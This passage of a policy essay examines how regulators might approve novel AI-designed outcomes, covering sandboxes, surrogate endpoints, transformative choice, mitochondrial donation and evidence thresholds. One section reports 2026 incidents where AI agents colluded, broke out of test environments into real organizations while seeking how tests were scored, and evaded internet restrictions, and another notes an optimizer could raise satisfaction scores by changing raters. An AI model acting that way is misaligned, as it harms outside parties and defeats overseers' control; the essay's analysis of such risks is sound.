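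The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Hellmann and colleagues point out that their statistical model treats firms' characteristics differently from Cornelli and colleagues' model. Their samples were also small, with 46 pairs of firms for company size and 38 for fundraising, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. In Cornelli and colleagues' study, firms began to raise more money in the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test would have been only half finished, and the advantage disappeared after about two years. This timing suggests that acceptance mattered more to investors than test results did, and Cornelli and colleagues interpret it as a sign that acceptance works as a certificate of quality. They also think the case officers' advice helped, because firms whose chief executive already had a legal background gained less.

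A sandbox may work poorly as a gate if investors treat entry as a sign of quality, because an applicant can then get much of what it wants before the trial has produced any evidence.

### What happened to customers

Neither team measured whether customers were better or worse off. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early, when they wrote, to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. In one encouraging result from the FCA's own report, bank customers who used a new savings product saved significantly more during the test than a comparable group who did not. But the test could not show whether they would still be better off at retirement.

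Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviewed ten years of sandboxes and found that the empirical research was almost entirely about benefits to the firms. The closest thing to evidence of consumer harm in her review is Doug Sarro's study of how Canadian regulators responded to risk on platforms for trading digital currencies, though Sarro did not estimate how many people lost money. He found that regulators generally acted when a danger resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or when people had already suffered enough harm to make inaction embarrassing. They also kept using the special sandbox arrangements to supervise platforms long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox.

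Sarro's finding comes from one study of one industry, but it is a bad sign for novel outcomes because it suggests that officials can watch a trial closely and still miss what is new about it. The FCA's tests were probably easier to supervise. In the first year, most of them applied new technology to traditional products, so officials already knew what a bad loan or a lost payment looked like.

### Promoting firms or testing them

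Allen argues that sandboxes promote firms more than they test them. An agency that has chosen a firm and helped design its trial is partly responsible for the firm's success, and may become its "cheerleader". Officials who get most of their information from the firm may also come to share its outlook. They may even be reluctant to share what they learn with regulators that run rival sandboxes.

She adds that participation is voluntary, which biases what the agency can learn. Firms have no reason to apply if their product already complies with the rules or if they think the rules don't cover it, so the agency doesn't learn about them.

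The interviews in *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* support part of this criticism. More than half of the firms interviewed said their tests were mainly meant to find out whether the product could satisfy the regulator, rather than whether it worked. The tests were not scientific experiments, and the customers did not necessarily resemble the product's eventual users. A firm that failed did not have to explain publicly what had gone wrong, so other firms and foreign regulators could not learn from it.

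But the same interviews provide the best reply to Allen. Firms that had expected a temporary exemption from regulation found that the FCA seldom compromised on its rules. A firm with 50 customers might need fewer precautions than one with 5,000, but it had to meet the same standard of protection. Many firms redesigned their products after talking to officials, before any customer had used them. On this view, a sandbox puts firms under supervision earlier than they otherwise would be. Some critics worry that sandboxes will be too strict. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2018 that regulators who host a sandbox may act as gatekeepers and slow innovation.

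Both descriptions can be accurate, since an official can improve a firm's product and also want the firm to succeed. Allen conceded in an earlier paper, *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019), that relaxing consumer protections might be justified if regulators learned enough from the trials. Testing similar products together in groups, as the FCA plans to do, would help regulators learn more by making the results easier to compare. A regulator of novel outcomes could go further by publishing every final report, including those on failures, and by giving the decision about the next gate to people who had no part in designing the trial.

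It could also ask whether a live trial is necessary. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research center, which found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Nearly two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for that report had seriously underestimated the cost of developing and running a sandbox. For the sleep treatment, officials could decide whether existing law lets an employer demand longer hours from people who don't sleep without running any trial.

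### Sandboxes for AI

Sandboxes have spread from finance to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes worldwide for data, AI or other technology, including 31 national ones that focus on AI. Financial sandboxes are also used to test AI. In 2025, 31% of applications to the FCA's sandbox and its related advice service involved AI, and one firm in the sandbox tested fully automated financial advice.

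The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to run at least one AI sandbox or share one with other states. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it. These sandboxes are mainly meant to help companies prepare high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements before the systems go on sale. Testing in real conditions is optional. The British government has proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would let companies in several industries test AI products under temporarily modified rules.

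Supporters of AI sandboxes argue that ordinary legislation is too slow. Allen quotes the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, who pointed out in 2023 that the EU had drafted its AI Act before chatbots such as ChatGPT appeared, and that a sandbox is easier to adjust than a statute. But Allen opposes rushing into AI sandboxes. Part of her case relies on doubts from 2024 about whether generative AI was useful, and these have become less convincing. Her argument about regulators who want their chosen firms to succeed does not depend on those doubts.

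Utah has a program that comes closer to staged approval. In one of its pilots, an AI system renews patients' prescriptions, and physicians review its first cases in each class of drugs, even if it has done well with other classes. This is a useful model for any gate that covers many related decisions, because it limits trust to the kinds of cases the system has handled well.

Human review works for prescriptions because a physician can usually tell whether a renewal was right. The physician compares a new method with an established standard, as did the adviser who checked automated financial advice. There is no established standard for deciding how many residents of a town should give up sleep.

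### When AI systems leave the test

A sandbox also depends on the test staying within the limits the regulator set. In 2026, AI agents being tested at two leading companies reached real systems outside their test environments.

The largest known case is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents were taking part in a test. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

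Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest test was in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had evaded restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

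These companies employ computer security experts and had strong reasons to avoid such incidents. None of the outside organizations had agreed to take part in a test. Regulators running a financial sandbox can usually assume that a product will stay within the limits of its authorization, because a product such as a savings account does not seek out customers on its own. An AI agent trying to raise its score may use any gap in its limits that helps, including one the testers do not know about. A test of a capable AI system may therefore not be low-risk, even if its designers have limited it to ten users.

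### Three boundaries around one town

Suppose a town of 20,000 people agrees to host a trial of the sleep treatment, taken as a daily tablet, and 4,000 adults volunteer. To confine the trial, the sponsor would need a legal boundary on what people may do, a technical boundary that makes some things physically difficult, and a social boundary, meaning that life outside the town goes on much as before.

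The trial's legal limits would resemble those of a restricted authorization. Only the town's clinics could supply the tablets, only registered residents could take them, and nobody could resell them. Employers could not require anyone to take part. The sponsor would need an exit plan that covered more than the supply of tablets, since some volunteers would have taken second jobs at night and would lose that income when they began to sleep again. The plan would also have to cover volunteers who moved away. Requiring them to give up the tablets might keep them from leaving, but letting them keep the tablets would spread the trial to wherever they went.

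Laws restrain people whom the authorities can identify and punish, and they apply only within a jurisdiction's borders. Allen reports that when an international network of financial regulators tried to run tests in several countries at once, 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. A trial in a town near a border would need the same kind of cooperation.

Technical limits would make the rules easier to enforce. Nurses could hand out one tablet at a time and watch each volunteer swallow it. The sponsor could keep the recipe secret. It could also choose a version that wears off within a day, so that a stolen box would keep someone awake for a few weeks at most. These precautions would probably work for some time, although a rival laboratory might eventually copy the tablet.

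The AI system that designed the treatment would be harder to contain than the tablets. If it also managed the trial, by adjusting doses, ordering supplies and arranging hospital shifts, it would need access to medical records, suppliers and employers, and each connection would give it a possible way out. It would be safer for the sponsor to fix the recipe beforehand and have people run the trial without the AI. The technical boundary would then only have to contain the tablets, although the trial would be slower and side effects might take longer to notice.

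The social boundary would probably fail first, even if everyone obeyed the law and no tablet left the town. Together, the 4,000 volunteers would gain about 32,000 waking hours a day. If they spent a quarter of that time on paid work over the internet, they would supply 8,000 extra hours a day, as much as 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Translators and bookkeepers in other towns would face new competition, even if they had never heard of the trial. Ambitious people might move to the town to join, and employers elsewhere might start asking job applicants whether they would be willing to stop sleeping.

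The outside world would also influence the town. The volunteers would still have relatives, customers and employers who slept, so the town would keep many outside habits. An island with few visitors would be easier to isolate, but its economy might be so unusual that the results would hardly apply elsewhere.

Researchers could measure some of the leakage by recording pay for night work in neighboring towns and in similar towns far away before the trial began, then checking whether pay in the two groups diverged. If it did, the sponsor would know that the trial was affecting people who had never agreed to it. The sponsor could try to prevent this by forbidding volunteers to sell their extra hours outside the town, but then the trial could not show what happens to other people's jobs when those who never sleep are free to compete for them.

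## Choosing what counts as success when values are unsettled

Researchers could confine a trial perfectly to one town and still reach the wrong conclusion if they measured the wrong thing. For example, doctors once gave heart patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat and learned only later that the drugs were killing people.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People often have extra heartbeats after a heart attack that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In the 1980s doctors knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and that an extra beat could lead to ventricular fibrillation, a quivering that stops the heart from pumping. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of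 Flecainide Toxicity*, early safety data had already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured stand-in for the result that mattered, survival. Doctors could count the beats in a day with a portable recorder, but they needed a large trial to find out whether patients lived longer.

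That trial began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centers. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a plan to enroll 4,400 patients and compare three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted only those in whom a drug improved the surrogate. Those patients then took either a drug or a placebo, assigned at random, without knowing which.

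In April 1989 the CAST researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
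| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo. That is one extra death for roughly every 21 patients treated. The researchers continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They ended the moricizine trial early too, because more patients were dying on the drug.

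A simple equation shows how a drug can improve a surrogate and still do harm. Let s be the drug's effect on the surrogate, a the change in the risk of death for each unit of s, and d the drug's effect on that risk by every other route. The total effect is

as + d.

A trial that measures only s provides no information about d and does not establish a. Scarred heart muscle might cause both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would save nobody. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if it captures a treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint, which would make d zero. Researchers can seldom check this without running the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

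*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier, smaller trial whose results were a warning. Cowley and colleagues gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks a drug called lorcainide and 47 others a placebo. Within six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide had died and only one on the placebo. Among those the researchers could still examine in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, and added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. But the arrhythmia figures left out the patients who had died. Researchers would make a similar mistake with the sleep treatment if they asked for opinions only from nurses still taking it.

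Philosophers often use the arrhythmia drugs to argue that a trial is better evidence than a plausible biological mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a different reading by the philosopher Holman, who sees the case as massive bias caused by drug companies' financial interests. On either reading, an applicant should not choose the endpoint for its own product.

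### Aducanumab

Regulators still use surrogate endpoints because patients can also die waiting for better evidence. American law lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

In 2021 the agency used this power to approve aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. When the company analyzed the fuller data, one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, and the other did not. Most of the FDA's outside advisers thought this evidence was too weak to show the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway because it reduced the plaques.

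Opponents pointed out that earlier drugs had lowered amyloid without helping patients' memories, and that aducanumab caused swelling or small bleeds in some patients' brains. Supporters replied that patients were losing their memories and had no treatment for the underlying disease. In a later trial, a similar antibody, lecanemab, reduced amyloid and modestly slowed decline, so the surrogate may be of some use. But that result cannot show that aducanumab worked, because each drug has its own value of d.

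### MDMA and the patient's own judgement

Everyone in the bitter dispute over aducanumab wanted patients to keep their memories, and everyone in the arrhythmia debate wanted patients to live. They disagreed only about whether a measurement predicted what they wanted, and a better trial could settle that. With a novel outcome, people might still disagree about whether the trial had succeeded even if researchers measured every consequence accurately.

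Psychiatry has a related difficulty because a treatment can affect the mind of the person reporting the result. In August 2024 the FDA refused to approve MDMA (ecstasy) combined with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval* notes that seven years earlier the agency had designated the treatment a breakthrough therapy because of promising early results.

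Psychiatric Times' *FDA Fast-Tracks Psychedelic Therapies for Depression, PTSD, and Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) lists the FDA's concerns as study design, how long the benefit lasted, and "functional unblinding", which means that patients can usually tell from the drug's effects whether they have taken it. Patients who expected MDMA to help might then report an improvement, and those who realized they had taken a placebo might be disappointed and report less. Independent raters scored the symptoms, but their scores still depended on what patients told them.

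MDMA can also make people feel trusting and less afraid, so a patient might describe the same life more favorably after taking it. Better blinding would not remove this effect. But in PTSD, a change of judgment can be part of the cure, because fear of a memory is much of the illness. Because doctors and patients already agree on what recovery looks like, researchers can look for evidence that depends less on the patient's interpretation, such as whether she has returned to work or can walk through a crowded shop months after the last dose.

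Even recording side effects involved a judgement about what was good. Rick Doblin, founder of MAPS, the charity that paid for the trials, maintains that the data were valid but concedes that researchers had not collected "positive adverse events" (MAPS, 2026). A regulator would want to know about even pleasant effects, such as euphoria, because they may lead people to misuse the drug.

The FDA's refusal letter asked for more research on how long the benefit lasts, on safety, and on reducing bias. BioSpace's *Psychedelics Space at a ‘Tipping Point’* reported that the letter, published in September 2025, showed the refusal was mainly about the trials' design and not about psychedelic drugs in general. In April 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the development of such drugs, and the agency issued vouchers for faster review of two other psychedelics. It published final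 guidance on psychedelic trials in July.

The company behind MDMA therapy, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, then applied again. According to MAPS, it did so without a new Phase III trial. *Q3 2026 Recap* (Derman, 2026) lists the new application among the main psychiatric news of the summer, but no decision. A second review may find that the agency undervalued some of the old evidence, but it cannot restore the blinding in trials that ended years ago.

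Other psychedelic drugs may reach patients first. BioSpace's *Deep dive* reported in September that Compass Pathways was submitting its application for psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, as a treatment for severe depression. The company says the drug succeeded in two Phase III trials. Two successful trials are stronger evidence than one, although patients taking psilocybin, too, can often tell that they have received the drug.

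### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined a more general form of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul imagines a person who could become a vampire. Friends who have already changed say that they love their new lives, and that no human can understand what it is like. The person cannot work out in advance how good life as a vampire would be. Her values might also change, so she might later approve of the choice by standards she does not hold now.

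Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformative experience. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and nothing else could, as a first taste of an unusual fruit does. It is personally transformative if it changes what someone most cares about. Having a child may do both. Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Paul argues that a person facing a transformative choice cannot assign those values because she has not had the experience, and that even if she could, she would not know whether to base them on what she cares about now or what she would care about afterwards.

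Suppose a nurse rates her ordinary life at 6 and expects a sleepless one to be worth 4. After a year on the sleep treatment she rates the sleepless life at 8 and thinks her old one was worth 3. If w is the weight on her earlier judgement and 1 − w the weight on her later one, the two lives are worth

ordinary life: 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w

sleepless life: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w.

The sleepless life scores higher if w is below 5/7 (about 0.71) and lower if w is above it. Researchers could measure all four ratings, assuming the nurse used the scale the same way both times, but not w, because it expresses how much her earlier judgement ought to count. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) defends this kind of method, in which people assign weights to their past, present and future values.

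Critics of Paul reply that people can learn from others. If most people like the nurse were glad they had taken the treatment, she would have some reason to expect the same, even without knowing what their lives felt like. This is a good reply when many people have already made the choice, but the first participants in a trial would have nobody to ask. A staged trial would produce such testimony, though from people whom the treatment might have changed.

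Paul suggests choosing instead by whether one wants to discover who one would become. That may be reasonable for an adult deciding about her own life, but it would be a poor basis for a regulator's decision because other people would bear the risks.

### Why later approval can mislead

People sometimes approve of their circumstances because they have learned to want no more than they can have. Philosophers call wants shaped this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen described a survey, taken in Bengal after the 1943 famine, in which widows were much less likely than widowers to report poor health, though he had reason to think the widows were in worse health.

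Even sincere, well-informed approval can also be weak evidence that the original decision was right. In a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenage girl who has a baby. The girl will probably love her child and be glad that this child exists, but it does not follow that she was right to have a baby at that age. Someone who gave up sleep and used the eight extra hours a day to raise a large family or start a business might feel the same way about that choice.

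The same doubt applies to people's present attachment to sleep. Nobody has ever been able to do without it, so people may have come to value it because they had no choice. If regulators discount the opinions of people who have adapted to the treatment, they need a reason not to discount those of people who have adapted to sleeping, or they will favor whatever already exists.

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. A trial could approximate this by having participants stop the tablets and sleep normally for three months before giving their opinion. Half the participants could start with the tablets and half with ordinary sleep, so that researchers could see whether people preferred whichever they had tried last. This would work only if the treatment wore off completely. Even then, a volunteer who returned to sleeping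 might miss a second job or friends she had made at night, and researchers would have to decide whether to count that as a benefit of the treatment or a harm caused by stopping.

Researchers could also ask people in advance which ways of changing their minds they would trust. Steiner calls these wishes meta-preferences, or preferences about how others should interpret and extend one's preferences. A volunteer might accept an opinion she formed by living without sleep and talking to her family, but not one caused by a side effect that made her content with everything. Researchers could then test for unusual contentment, perhaps by asking about matters unrelated to sleep, and they would be applying a condition she had chosen herself.

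That precaution is particularly important if an optimizer designed the treatment. In a reply to a reader of *Goodhart*, Steiner said he would not trust his own evaluations in strange situations, least of all in ones somebody had chosen because they made his evaluations strange. An AI system that searched for treatments with high satisfaction scores could find one that raised scores by changing the people who gave them.

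### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain's approval of mitochondrial donation is probably the best precedent for allowing something ethically new. Mitochondria have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Some faults in it cause severe and often fatal disease. British doctors use a method called pronuclear transfer. They remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilized egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA, taken from the mother's fertilized egg. The child has nuclear DNA from the two parents and mitochondrial DNA mostly from the donor. A girl born this way could pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children.

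Expert panels reviewed the science of mitochondrial donation several times, and the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), consulted the public. In 2015, Parliament passed regulations allowing the treatment. Another panel found the techniques safe enough for patients before the HFEA approved what it called "cautious clinical use" in 2016, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Mitochondrial donation approved for clinical practice*. The HFEA licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017.

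The clinic needed approval for each patient as well as a license. HFEA's *Mitochondrial donation treatment* explains that the regulator judges each application against legal tests, with independent expert advice. By May 2023 it had approved 32 patients. Only women at very high risk of passing on a serious disease can apply. Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment* adds that they must also be unlikely to benefit from preimplantation genetic testing, in which doctors choose the embryo with the lowest risk.

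*Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, published by the Newcastle team in 2025, reported that 22 patients had undergone the procedure. Eight had become pregnant, there had been eight births, and one pregnancy was continuing. Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from an undetectable level to 16% of the total.

A companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, reported that all eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally, though none was older than five. One later had high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, and both responded to treatment. Another had epilepsy that went away by itself. BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* counts three children with health problems and says none of the problems appeared to result from the donation. These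 results are encouraging, but eight small children cannot reveal a rare harm or one that begins in middle age.

There have also been far fewer births than supporters predicted. A critical commentary in Editorji's *UK achieves 8 healthy births with mitochondrial donation* (2025) compares the number with an early projection of 150 a year and calls for more openness about the program. Strict eligibility rules probably explain some of the difference, but Parliament might have weighed the risks differently if it had expected about one birth a year.

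The British process was strong because it gave different questions to different people and did not treat good laboratory results as an answer to the ethical question. Scientists reported on safety, Parliament decided whether the country would accept children with DNA from three people, and the HFEA decided which patients qualified.

Parliament's task was easier than it would be with the sleep treatment, because almost everyone shares the aim of having a healthy child. Only the means and some of the consequences were new. The children's later approval could not have settled the matter, because most people are glad to be alive and these particular children would not exist without the treatment Parliament considered.

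### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's limit on embryo research shows how people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the values behind it. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists keep human embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. Some people regard an early embryo as a human being with full rights, and others as a cluster of cells. The limit did not fully satisfy either group, but it let research continue under restriction. It became law in 1990, and most countries that permit such research have since adopted similar limits.

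The legal limit for embryo research is 14 days from fertilization or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is the first visible sign of the body's axis. Inspectors can check the number of days and the presence of the streak, but not when an embryo acquires moral importance.

For decades the 14-day limit had little effect, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on medical ethics, reports that scientists can now do so, and that they destroy embryos at 14 days only because the law requires it. Research on the following two weeks might help explain miscarriages and birth defects. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

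Critics can fairly ask what purpose a limit serves if people move it as soon as it constrains them. The best answer is that Warnock's committee was weighing moral concern against the value of research, and that value has risen. But because the value grows with technology, people will be able to make the same argument for moving a 28-day limit. A legislature that extends the limit should therefore explain why the moral concern permits the extension, not only why scientists would find it useful.

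*Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023) reports that most of the 70 participants in a British discussion project supported some extension or modification of the rule, provided regulation remained strict. The group was far too small to represent the country, though its members had time to learn about the subject. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has since held a Citizens' Summit with more than 100 people broadly representative of the population, and separate conversations with groups that medical research often overlooks. Its *Public dialogue* describes fictional audio scenes that presented three possible futures for the rule, including one in which a Christian father and daughter disagree about embryo research. Such stories can help people imagine an unfamiliar situation, but their writers have a good deal of influence over participants' answers.

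A legislature can accept one new practice and decline another even when its own advisers support both, as the Dutch parliament did with embryo research. On November 10, 2026, its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the law keeps the 14-day limit on growing embryos and forbids implanting the ones created for research. The country's Health Council had recommended a 28-day limit, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*.

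Embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells, mimic early development but fall outside Britain's existing rules. The Nuffield Council recommends treating them in law as distinct from embryos, banning their implantation for reproduction, and creating a regulatory sandbox for the research. It warns that classifying them as embryos would be disproportionate, and says that a similar interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. A regulator of novel AI outcomes would face the same choice between applying an existing category and creating a new one whenever an applicant proposed something just outside a legal definition.

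### Admitting only what settled endpoints can judge

The most cautious rule for novel outcomes would admit a proposal only if people already agreed on how to judge every important result. This would give reviewers little room to impose their own tastes. It would allow new means to familiar ends, such as Armstrong's laser and the gene therapy for baby KJ.

However, it would exclude most of the truly unfamiliar outcomes that staged approval exists to consider. Officials under pressure to approve something would also be tempted to call an endpoint settled and ignore the rest. If they approved the sleep treatment because it reduced accidents, they would be using road safety as a surrogate for a good life. In the equation above, d would contain everything people disputed.

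Settled endpoints can still justify refusing the treatment. If it caused heart disease or killed participants, the regulator could reject it without deciding what waking hours are for. The regulator could also approve a narrow medical use, since doctors and patients might agree on how to judge a treatment for a severe sleep disorder even if they could not agree on whether healthy people should have it.

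### Requiring endorsement before and after

A second rule would require both participants and outsiders to give their approval before the trial and again afterwards. Each of these four judgements would make up for a weakness in another.

| Who judges | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | They have not yet adapted to the outcome, but do not know what it is like. | They know what it is like, but it may have changed their values. |
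| Outsiders | They can object to effects on themselves, but may reject anything strange. | They have seen those effects and have not had the treatment, but may have adapted to the new situation or envy the participants. |

The outsiders for the sleep treatment should include partners, children, colleagues and people in neighboring towns, and also a random sample of people with no connection to the trial.

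Researchers would have to count everyone who started. Suppose 200 nurses began the trial, 150 were still taking the tablets after a year, and 120 of those approved. Reporting 80% approval would be misleading, because only 60% of the original group had stayed and approved. The 50 who left might have the most useful opinions, since they had lived both with and without the tablets and preferred life without them.

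The rule has a conservative bias. Requiring everybody's prior approval would have blocked changes that later generations came to value, such as votes for women, because many people opposed them at the time. It would be fairer to ask people beforehand only whether they accepted a limited trial and how it would be judged, and to ask about wider use afterwards. Approval from all four groups would then be strong evidence, though not proof, because participants and outsiders could gradually come to share the same mistake.

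### Leaving each case to a public decision

Under a third rule, a legislature, a referendum or a citizens' assembly would decide each case. Steiner believes there is no hidden fact about how people's values apply to a strange outcome. If so, approval is partly a choice, and people have more reason to accept a choice made by representatives they can remove, an advantage no endpoint can provide. If Steiner is wrong, a vote is less useful, because a majority can be mistaken about the fact.

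The drawback is that public decisions are slow and a few votes can decide them. The Dutch embryo law would have failed if two senators had changed sides, even though the facts about embryos would have been the same. Legislators also could not debate thousands of AI proposals a year, so they would depend on summaries. Armstrong's warning about seductive descriptions applies to a parliament as much as to a single user. Majorities can also approve a benefit for themselves at the expense of a minority, such as people who cannot take the tablets for medical reasons.

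The British approach to mitochondrial donation suggests how to combine the three rules. The legislature would decide whether to allow trials of a kind of outcome, and within what limits. For the sleep treatment, it might allow a trial with adult volunteers and forbid employers to require participation. An independent regulator would then decide on individual trials, refusing any that failed a settled endpoint such as survival. The regulator would collect the judgements of participants and outsiders, and would need the legislature's consent again before the treatment spread far enough to change life for people who had declined it. The applicant could propose ways to measure success, but neither it nor any AI system that had helped design the treatment would have a say in the final choice.

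Even this arrangement would leave some people without a say. According to BioNews, children have been born through mitochondrial donation in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece, where the British Parliament's permission isn't needed. Other countries would also have no vote in a British decision to allow the sleep treatment, although their workers might soon be competing with people who never slept.

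## Setting the pass mark when the applicant searches for ways to pass

Once people have agreed on how to measure success, someone still has to set the pass mark, which is how strong the evidence must be before a reviewer lets a proposal through. If 200 nurses on the sleep treatment have fewer accidents than 200 who still sleep, the difference may be luck. The pass mark determines how often bad proposals succeed.

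### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can approve something useless or harmful (a Type I error) or refuse something that would have helped (a Type II error). In a trial of a given size, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A regulator that refused everything would never make a Type I error. A larger trial can reduce both errors, but it takes longer and exposes more people to possible harm.

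Companies usually design a drug trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and a drug that works as hoped has about an 80% chance. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these conventions came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Rejecting a good batch of machine parts does much less harm than refusing a good drug to dying patients.

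The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on what companies submit, so it is not the same as the 2.5%, though the two are easy to confuse. If half the drugs tested are useless, about 3% of those that pass will be useless, but if 99% are useless, about 76% of those that pass will be.

### The cost of delay

Officials have a reason to be too strict, because the people harmed by a bad approval are easier to identify than those harmed by a refusal. A family may learn that a drug killed a relative, but will seldom learn that a drug still in trials would have saved him.

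In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug amendments had made American regulation too strict. The number of new drugs fell sharply after the law passed, and he found little sign that those still reaching the market were better. He concluded that patients had lost more from going without new drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones.

Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that companies may have run out of easy discoveries. They also doubted that Peltzman could tell from drug sales which drugs worked. Other economists later compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but more in the United States. This suggests that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, though it was not the only cause of the decline. Whether the law was worth that loss depends largely on how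 many disasters like thalidomide it prevented, which nobody can observe.

### Matching the pass mark to the disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed choosing the pass mark by comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Leaving out costs during the trial itself, the expected cost is

p₀αC₁ + p₁βC₂.

Here p₀ is the probability that the drug is useless and p₁ the probability that it works. α and β are the chances of a wrong approval and a wrong refusal, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses from those mistakes.

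They measured both harms on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. A wrong approval exposes patients to side effects, which they put at 0.07 per patient. A wrong refusal leaves patients with their disease, which they put at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed that a new drug was equally likely to work or not, then calculated the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. The full model also includes the harm to participants who take a useless drug, and the delay for everyone else when the trial of a good drug recruits more people.

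The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best false-pass rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The 2015 version gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes.

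This reasoning, like the FDA's, implies that the sleep treatment should face a strict test. But a regulator would have trouble estimating the model's inputs. Doctors use agreed scores for the severity of diseases, but nobody has a score for losing the night as a time of rest. C₁ would also have to include effects, some of them permanent, on people who never took a tablet. And a 50% chance of success is a generous assumption for a proposal unlike anything people have tried.

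The model also assumes that the pass mark does not affect which drugs companies develop. FEE, an American free-market organization, objects that expensive trials discourage companies from developing good drugs, so a strict pass mark does more harm than the model implies. But a lax test may encourage companies to submit bad drugs.

### What a clean record leaves possible

Suppose n people try a treatment and none of them dies. If each person independently has a probability p of dying, the chance that nobody dies is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, researchers can rule out only the values of p that make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

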